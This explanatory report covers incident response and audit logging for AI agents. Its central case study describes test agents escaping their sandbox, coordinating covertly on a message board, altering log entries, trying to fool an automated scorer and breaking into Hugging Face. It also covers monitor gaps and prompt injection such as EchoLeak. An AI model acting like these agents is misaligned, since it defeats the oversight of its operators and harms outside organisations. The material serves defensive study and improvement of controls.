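# Incident Reporting, Audit Logging and Post-Incident Review for Advanced AI Before AGI

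## What are detective and corrective controls, and when can they help?

Detective and corrective controls are the measures an organisation uses to notice that something has gone wrong and then put it right. For advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the main ones are logs of what a system did, monitoring of those logs, incident reports, investigations into causes, and the withdrawal of a faulty model. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response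 in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines such events and lists ten practices for handling them.

### Three kinds of control

*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines a control as any measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". It notes that a control may not have the effect people intend or assume.

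Auditors and security engineers often sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a harmful event from happening. A detective control reveals the event while it is under way or afterwards. A corrective control ends the event, repairs the damage or removes the cause. Saylor Academy's online course material *Security Frameworks* uses the example of an intruder. A lock keeps the intruder out, an alarm brings the guards or the police, and recovery work gets the organisation back to normal.

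The same three steps apply when a developer tests how well an AI model can hack. The preventive step is to cut the test machine off from the internet. The detective step is to run a second program that reads everything the model does and alerts an engineer if the model contacts an outside machine. In the corrective step, the engineer stops the test, cancels any passwords the model obtained, and closes the gap that let the traffic out.

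The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the internal-control rules for federal agencies, uses only two categories and treats correction as part of detection. In GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a detective control discovers an unintended event so that managers can correct it, and its effectiveness depends on how promptly they do. GAO also notes that corrective action can address the event itself or the weakness in the process that led to it. An AI developer could address the event by going back to an earlier version of a model, and the weakness by changing the training that made the newer version misbehave.

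GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally the most cost-efficient use of resources. It says there may be "rare situations" where prevention would work better but managers cannot put it in place, and that they should then strengthen and speed up detection instead. Such situations look less rare with AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design their security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A developer who accepts that advice has to plan for exploits that prevention does not stop.

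The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed safety measures from 13 documents and sorted them by type rather than timing, under governance, technical security, operations and transparency. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 of the measures and monitoring after deployment for 50, though the researchers warn that how often a measure is mentioned doesn't show how important it is. They define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Preventive controls mostly reduce likelihood, while detective and corrective controls mostly reduce impact, but a correction that removes the cause also makes another event less likely.

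### The basic vocabulary

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. For example, a company might ask an agent to find out why its website is slow. Each action the agent takes through software, such as opening a file or running a command, is a tool call. The reasoning the model writes out before it acts is its chain of thought. The transcript is the full record of the run: the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system did, which the company keeps so that others can check it later. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads the activity or the logs and raises alerts.

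Suppose the agent comes across an administrator's password and uses it to restart a payments server that it had no permission to touch. Even if every payment goes through, this is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set by its operator. If an engineer had found the exposed password before any agent used it, that would have been a near miss, meaning an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

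Others draw these lines differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether to count events that could have caused harm but didn't. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, counts only events that led to harm, so it would exclude the harmless restart of the payments server. Legal definitions are narrower still. Sidhu and colleagues note that the choice of definition influences what organisations monitor, report and investigate.

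### Control incidents

The October 2026 guidance covers one type of incident. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call advanced AI. Johnson describes SI as the term the US government now prefers. The term can mislead, because the guidance describes an SI agent as a generative model plus software that gives it tools, which fits agents that companies already use.

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. An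 SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. An event can be either or both.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
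|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals a customer database without using AI | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's server, though nobody told it to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads them sends out private files | No | Yes |

Security engineers call the trick in the last row prompt injection. The agencies treat the agent's resulting behavior as instructed action because an adversary gave the instruction. This distinction is useful to investigators. After a prompt injection, they mainly need to find out how the attacker's text reached the agent, whereas after a control incident they mainly need to find out why the agent acted as it did with no attacker involved.

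Official usage is not yet uniform. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, such as unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of systems. That sounds stricter than the formal definition, under which an agent that never leaves its developer's own machines can still cause a control incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a much wider class, "SI incidents", which includes attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction. Two counts of "AI incidents" may therefore cover very different events.

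### The five stages

The agencies arrange their practices in five stages and wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
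| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

The Prepare stage includes most of the prevention, such as limits on what agents can access, which networks they can reach and how they can communicate with one another. It also includes much of the groundwork for correction. A developer cannot improvise a way to cut off a running agent during an incident, so NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to set up that mechanism in advance, along with severity scores, drills and a channel for outsiders to report an agent on their systems.

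A speaker's abstract in a NIST workshop programme (2026) lists the four phases of traditional incident response as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The new scheme gives reporting its own stage but splits post-incident review between two others, with the analysis of evidence under Respond and the strengthening of containment under Recover. Reporting covers two activities, which slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish as formal notification to a designated authority and the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

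### A simple model of the benefit

A rough formula helps to show what each control contributes:

H ≈ r × (d + c) + R

Here H is the total harm, r is the rate at which damage accumulates, d is the time to detect the event, c is the time from detection to containment, and R is the harm from later repeats of the same failure.

In an invented case, a company's faulty agent deletes 200 customer records an hour. The company notices after 40 hours and needs another 10 to stop it, so the event destroys 200 × 50 = 10,000 records. If nobody fixes the cause, the company can expect two more events over the following year, each as bad as the first. R is then 20,000 and the total is 30,000. The table below shows the effect of improving one thing at a time, assuming the improvement also applies to the repeats.

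| Change | Records lost per event | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A monitor cuts detection from 40 hours to 4 | 2,800 | 8,400 |
| A shutdown mechanism cuts containment from 10 hours to 1 | 8,200 | 24,600 |
| A root-cause fix cuts expected repeats from 2 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Tighter permissions halve the rate of deletion | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Monitor, shutdown mechanism and root-cause fix together | 1,000 | 1,500 |

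The monitor reduces harm the most in this example only because slow detection was the largest part of the problem. The shutdown mechanism saves 5,400 records with or without the monitor, but that is 18% of the harm without the monitor and 64% with it. The tighter permissions are a preventive control that lowers the rate, and perfect prevention would reduce the total to zero.

Audit logs are not in the table because they have no effect until someone uses them. They then make detection, containment and the root-cause fix faster, or possible at all. Incident reports mostly affect R, often for developers other than the one that wrote the report. Accounting for repair requires an extra factor. For example, if the company can restore 80% of the deleted records from backups, the original 30,000 falls to 6,000.

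The formula's weakest assumption is that harm accrues at a constant rate. Some harm happens almost all at once. If an agent publishes a confidential file, the damage may be complete within a minute, so a monitor that cuts detection from 40 hours to 4 prevents very little of it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, warns in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that damage from a hijacked agent would already be under way by the time anyone detected the compromise, and that access to email or bank accounts lets an agent do far more damage. Such access raises r in the formula. Harm can also accelerate, for instance if an agent uses each system it enters to reach several more, and early hours of delay then lead to more harm than the formula implies. The formula also omits false alarms, and Sidhu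 and colleagues point out that high alert volumes create a lot of work for the people who must check them.

### When after-the-fact controls help

These controls help only under certain conditions, the most obvious being that people can repair the harm. In the example, backups restored most of the records, but no one can undo a death or the leak of a medical history.

Investigators also need logs that have been kept and that the agent could not edit. Systems in which many agents work together are a particular concern. Sidhu and colleagues report that agents' existing memory systems may not support tracing and investigation well enough. The October guidance also tells testers to search their environments for places where agents could persist and for unauthorised communication channels. Johnson explains that agents could use these to leave notes and collaborate in secret. A transcript of one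 agent's run might then miss much of what happened.

Humans must still be able to stop the system, so they need to know when to stop it. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing, because there was too much data for people to read. An engineer may therefore have a working off switch but depend on an AI system to warn them when to use it. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. Johnson reports that they also want senior executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

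Finally, similar events have to recur often enough for people to learn from them. Many of the companies' own researchers told Johnson's outlet or others that hundreds, even thousands, of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Such a loose estimate suggests that much of the information about these escapes was never collected. Near misses can also provide lessons without causing further harm.

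The argument for relying on these controls is that all four conditions still broadly hold in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The owner of a server that an agent has broken into can usually rebuild it. Developers run their agents on machines they control, so they can keep logs and cut the power. Many copies of one model do similar work, so its failures tend to repeat. This judgement concerns typical cases, and events such as the agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 cast some doubt on it.

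More capable systems would worsen every term of the formula. They could do damage faster, and detection would take longer if they could recognise and evade a monitor. Containment would become much harder if a model could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control. NIST, NSA and CISA already ask developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model unmonitored. Learning from earlier incidents also offers no protection against a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

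The conditions may fail at different times, and earlier for an agent with access to a bank's payment system than for one that drafts reports. There is no reason to expect them to fail together or at the moment someone declares AGI. Developers can test some of them now by restoring a backup, trying to alter a log from inside the agent's environment, or running a shutdown drill. The agencies' practices already include drills for detection, response and recovery.

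## What did the Hugging Face break-in show about these controls?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Neither OpenAI nor an attacker had told them to, so this was both a control and a cybersecurity incident. Both companies and an outside team have since published accounts detailed enough to follow each control from the first warning to the final shutdown.

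The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and build a working attack on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

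Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) measured the scale of the break-in from inside OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that between July 8 and July 13 about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted the agents' actions instead, and its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions logged between July 9 and July 13.

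### The warnings before the break-in

The trouble began two months earlier, in training. On May 8 OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that it could not finish without the internet. The agent attacked an internal service that supplied software packages, one of the few tools it could reach. The attack failed, but the agent left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which also lacked something it needed, used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for help. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents could leave notes without hacking the service because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for it.

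By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. So more than six weeks before the break-in, people at OpenAI had seen both behaviors that later made it possible. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told or what it did next.

The delay was harmful because OpenAI was still training models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It dates the start of training for the highly persistent model to June 11 and notes that this model could benefit from the messages earlier models had left. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication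 and for probing their surroundings. The probing became more common during one training run. The next model may have learned from the fault, whereas a fault in ordinary software stays the same when a company ignores a warning about it.

On June 26 agents gained administrator access to the package service and created an account that let them keep that access. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

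The detective control mostly worked in this case. The tool recorded the activity and raised an alert, and the investigators understood much of what was happening. OpenAI has not explained the investigators' advice. One plausible reason for it is that the agents were supposed to be hacking, so signs of hacking did not look alarming. The investigators also seem to have missed the previous day's takeover, since OpenAI first mentions finding evidence of it on July 5.

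The agents had already generated so much traffic that the package service went down late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found the unauthorised account and the software that let agents run commands on the server. They took the service offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. Within hours they were running a rebuilt version with the known routes blocked. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the package service's software.

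That would be a good response to a compromised server, but it did much less about the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board on June 27. That information had not reached the people who could have treated the agents' behavior as the underlying problem. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

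### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online. That afternoon they set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 50 agents had joined it within a few hours. On July 10 an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

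Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers on July 11. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

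The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, because many were already sure their tasks had no solution. The difference affects what OpenAI should fix, since better protection for answer keys would do little to deter an agent that is not looking for them.

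OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening, although it had plenty of evidence. The package service stored the messages, and OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' runs, though these had gaps and the agents had altered some entries. On July 9 OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent found another way out shortly afterwards. OpenAI does not say whether the blocked attempt raised an alert. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had focused them on staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. On July 13 agents regained administrator access to the rebuilt package service, and OpenAI's monitoring did not pick up related activity until six days later.

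### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack first, even though it had no access to the agents' reasoning and no reason to expect them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company explains that it uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security signals, and that several signals together pointed to a compromise. It published the disclosure on July 16 and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

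The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company cut off their access on Monday, July 13, so detection probably took a day or two. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

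Speed mattered because so much of the attack happened at once. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Date | Actions reconstructed |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

About 28% of the actions came on the first two days, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. Another 44% came on the day they got in. An alert that brought in a responder on Saturday evening would have caught the attack in its busiest phase, while a response on Monday morning came after most of it was over. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the individual actions failed, but defenders still had a very large volume of evidence to interpret.

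Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and reconstruct the attack, and reports that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety guardrails, which are meant to prevent attacks, blocked the investigation because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

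The corrective work went fairly well. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no tampering with public models or datasets, but it could not undo the copying of private code and data. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers found over 80,000 pieces of the agents' attack code on public web pages in September, along with Hugging Face access keys. Hugging Face had not known of that list of pages. It told the researchers that the contents duplicated material it already had, and that it had revoked the keys in July. Its reconstruction of the attack therefore seems to have been thorough, but the public clean-up was still incomplete more than two months later.

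### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know which model had carried out the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service, eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI began its response because of this attack, which was separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

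Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine. This harm happened after detection had succeeded, during the time to containment (c in the previous section's formula).

On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. The staff asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of OpenAI's package service. According to Willison, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

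Hugging Face's public disclosure was prompt and useful to other defenders, but it was the direct exchange of technical evidence that led OpenAI to its own agents. Hugging Face had traces of an attacker it could not identify, and OpenAI had the attacker's transcripts but did not know who all the victims were. Comparing credentials and server addresses on July 17 might have revealed the connection that day, although it is unclear how much of this evidence either company had found by then.

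Fully stopping the models took longer. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

### Recording, noticing, escalating and acting

A warning can fail at four points. A system may not record the event, nobody may notice the record, the person who notices it may not tell anyone with the authority to respond, or someone with that authority may decide not to respond. The table applies these four points to OpenAI's controls.

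| Event | Recorded? | Noticed? | Escalated? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, late May | Yes | Yes, by an internal team | Not to incident-response leaders | No action reported |
| Scanning of the network, June 27 | Yes | Yes, by a monitoring tool and responders | To on-call staff | No, the run continued |
| Takeover of the package service, June 26 to July 5 | Yes | Yes, after about nine days | Partly, as leaders did not know of the board | Partly, as OpenAI fixed the server but resumed the tests |
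| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 8 to 13 | Yes, with some gaps | Not by OpenAI at the time | No | No |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after five and a half hours |

Inadequate recording was the smallest of OpenAI's problems. More detailed logs would not have changed the outcome on June 27, because staff already had the relevant facts and let the run continue. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have helped most between July 8 and July 13, when nobody at OpenAI was watching. In May and June, OpenAI mainly lacked a rule for what to do when agents start communicating without permission.

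It is less clear whether stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the break-in. It would probably have ended the agents' control of the package service a week sooner. But when OpenAI did stop and rebuild the service on July 5, the agents found a new way out within days of the restart. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would also have needed to recognise that the agents would keep trying, and to postpone further tests until it had dealt with that.

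### Would OpenAI's product guardrails have caught it?

After the incident, OpenAI tested its product guardrails on records of what the agents had done and concluded that the guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

OpenAI had turned off its filters for dangerous hacking requests because they would have interfered with the ExploitGym test. ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would have flagged the agents' assigned work, and an engineer could not have used those flags to tell when an agent had gone beyond it.

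The findings on auto-review are more relevant. In auto-review, a second model checks risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task can fall to less than 1% of its usual level when they run with the software and standing instructions from its coding product. This is encouraging for prevention, but it isn't evidence about detection.

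The strongest claim is OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When one found the message board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

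In all of these tests, OpenAI already knew what kind of behavior it was looking for, and it acknowledges that this helped it improve its searches. It does not report how many false alarms the monitoring would produce across ordinary research runs, and staff who receive too many will start to dismiss them. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### What OpenAI promised to change

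OpenAI's plan of action covers security, monitoring, model training and incident response. To notice problems sooner, the company is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also adding sensors to its machines and setting up tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

To speed up escalation, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

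Under the new rule, if the 12:03 alert on July 19 had triggered a page, a pause would have been due by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Even if the notification had taken its full 30 minutes, the pause would have come in time. The rule might also have changed the decision of June 27, when staff confirmed that the activity behind an alert was real but judged that it did not warrant a stop. The new rule makes pausing the default, though someone would still have had to class the alert as severe.

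For this reason, the less technical part of the plan may matter just as much. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing incident response plan to close gaps in responsibility between its security, safety and research teams. The protocol will specify which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Nobody has publicly said who approved the restart on July 7.

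Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI published the plan. The "Changes made" section lists several tools and rules that OpenAI was still developing, including a way to halt evaluations across the whole company, automatic termination when nobody answers a page, and the severity levels for escalation.

### What remains unexplained

The largest gaps in OpenAI's account concern people's decisions. OpenAI gives the times of the agents' actions to the minute but does not explain what happened to the observation in May, what the on-call staff considered on June 27, or why it thought it was safe to resume the evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. It concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response and says a separate review of its processes is continuing.

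The independent investigation does not fill these gaps. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did and why, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues also list broader questions they did not cover, such as whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

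Some evidence suggests a wider pattern. Swarm traces reports that three people at a startup, Parse, learned on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. The researchers link this to other cases in which the agents used outside websites to share answers to test questions. They also complain that neither company had disclosed many of the details they found. If the researchers are right about the June activity, several outside companies may have had evidence of the problem in their records before the break-in, without knowing what it was or whom to tell.

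## What should an audit log of an AI agent contain, and can it be trusted?

OpenAI and Hugging Face could reconstruct the July break-in because their systems had recorded most of it as it happened. Missing records are harder to make up for with AI agents than with ordinary software. Engineers can often reproduce a software bug by running the program again, but an agent may act differently the second time, and the web page or message that misled it may be gone.

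### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what information would confirm or rule out each one. They identify three kinds of information: activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

The activity log should record all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including the web pages it read and its chain of thought. It should also record the inputs and outputs of each component, because most agents contain not only a model but also filters and code that passes text between the model and its tools. If that code cuts off half an error message, the model may fail to fix a bug because it never saw the whole message. If the log showed only what the tool produced, and not what reached the model, the failure would look like carelessness by the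 model.

The documentation should identify the exact model version and list what changed in each update, so that investigators can check whether a recent change introduced the fault. Settings such as random seeds help them rerun the incident. For each tool, they need to know its version, what it allowed the agent to do, and how the agent got access. The agent might have used its user's password, its developer's password, or an account it created for itself.

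In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to extend this list. They focused mainly on attacks on agents, but they think the same description could help with cases like OpenAI's, in which the agents were the attackers. Their additions include everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, every message between agents, and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. They also want separate records of what an agent could do and what it did. For example, an agent may have had permission to publish code on its own, even though a person approved each release.

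Much of this information is useless at the wrong level of detail. A log may show that an agent clicked a region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". Clocks on different machines may also disagree, so two agents' logs can show the same events in a different order. Pustozerova and colleagues treat these as open problems. They describe their list as preliminary and have not settled which fields should be mandatory.

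The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the records organisations keep should, at a minimum, include prompts, outputs, tool calls and the agent's search queries. It also advises them to decide in advance which team is responsible for AI incidents. The log should also name that team, so that whoever first finds a problem knows whom to call.

### A worked example

Suppose a food company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The company owes Dunmore Packaging €1,250, but the agent sends the money to another supplier, Dunmore Packing. The table shows an invented log of the run and the question each field answers.

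| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model 4.1; agent software 2.7, installed the day before | Did a recent update cause this? |
| Standing instructions | "Pay approved invoices. Check the supplier's name before paying." | What rules did the agent have? |
| Responsible owner | Head of accounts | Who must respond? |
| Delegation | Month-end agent, started by the accounts manager | Where did the task come from? |
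| Permission | Company payment account; no approval needed below €2,000 | Could the agent do this alone? |
| Entry 1, 09:14:02: request | Pay invoice 447 from Dunmore Packaging, €1,250 | Was the request correct? |
| Entry 2, 09:14:05: tool call and result | Search for "Dunmore" returns Dunmore Packaging (account 206) and Dunmore Packing (account 315) | What information did the agent have? |
| Entry 3, 09:14:09: reasoning and tool call | "Two matches. The second was updated more recently, so I'll use that." Sends €1,250 to account 315 | What did the agent do, and what reason did it give? |
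| Entry 4, 09:14:10: result | Bank accepts the payment, confirmation 860 | Did the action take effect, and can the bank trace it? |

An investigator could explain most of this mistake in a few minutes. The request was correct, but the search returned two similar names and the agent chose between them by date, although its instructions told it to check the name. Nobody reviewed the payment because it was below the limit. The company could make the agent use supplier numbers, or it could require approval whenever a search finds more than one match. It should also test the software update from the day before, which may have played a part.

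The bank's own records would show only a payment of €1,250 made with valid credentials, which looks perfectly normal.

If the log left out fields, the investigator could not rule out other explanations. They might think the model had invented the account number if the search results were missing, and without the delegation field they could not check whether the month-end agent had passed on a garbled name. A log that named the search tool but omitted the text it returned could also hide an attack. If the record for Dunmore Packing had contained hidden text telling agents to use account 315, this would be a prompt injection, and the company would need to treat it as a crime.

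The same difficulty arose in practice with EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for its user's request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An outsider would need the text the model received and its reasoning to find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

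### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

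Pustozerova and colleagues report that the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act also leaves the contents of the log fairly open. Article 12 states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but lists required contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Pustozerova and colleagues note that these provisions do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. A company might therefore comply and still be unable to answer many of the questions in the table. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

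Six months may also be too short. An attacker could plant a false supplier record in an agent's memory in January and wait until September to send an invoice. If the company deleted its January logs in July, its remaining logs would show the payment but not how the false record got into the agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues raise this concern about attacks that build up gradually, and expect some organisations to protect themselves by logging more than the law requires.

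In the US, the voluntary October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA puts retaining evidence in its Respond stage, but a response team can preserve only what systems were already set up to record. The Prepare stage covers some of that setup. There, the agencies tell developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. In November, NIST listed monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work, so more detailed official advice may follow.

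### What logging costs

Text costs little to store. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts from the July break-in, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was 5 million tokens, at about four bytes each, the whole set would be 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Screenshots and copies of files take far more space, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, many more than the 1,300 transcripts studied. But reading the logs probably cost more than storing them. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models over six working days, or roughly $300 per transcript.

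Companies can reduce this cost by organising logs before they need them. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants US federal agencies to base their logging strategy on whether they can use the logs when they are attacked. In the payment example, separate fields for the tool, amount and permission would let the company find every payment above €1,000 with a simple search. If the same facts were only in long transcripts, the company might have to pay for an AI model to read them all.

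Privacy is a more serious objection. The invoice log contains little personal information, but the log of an agent that manages someone's email could include their medical appointments and private conversations. EU data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need, while investigators would like companies to keep almost everything because investigators can't know in advance what will matter.

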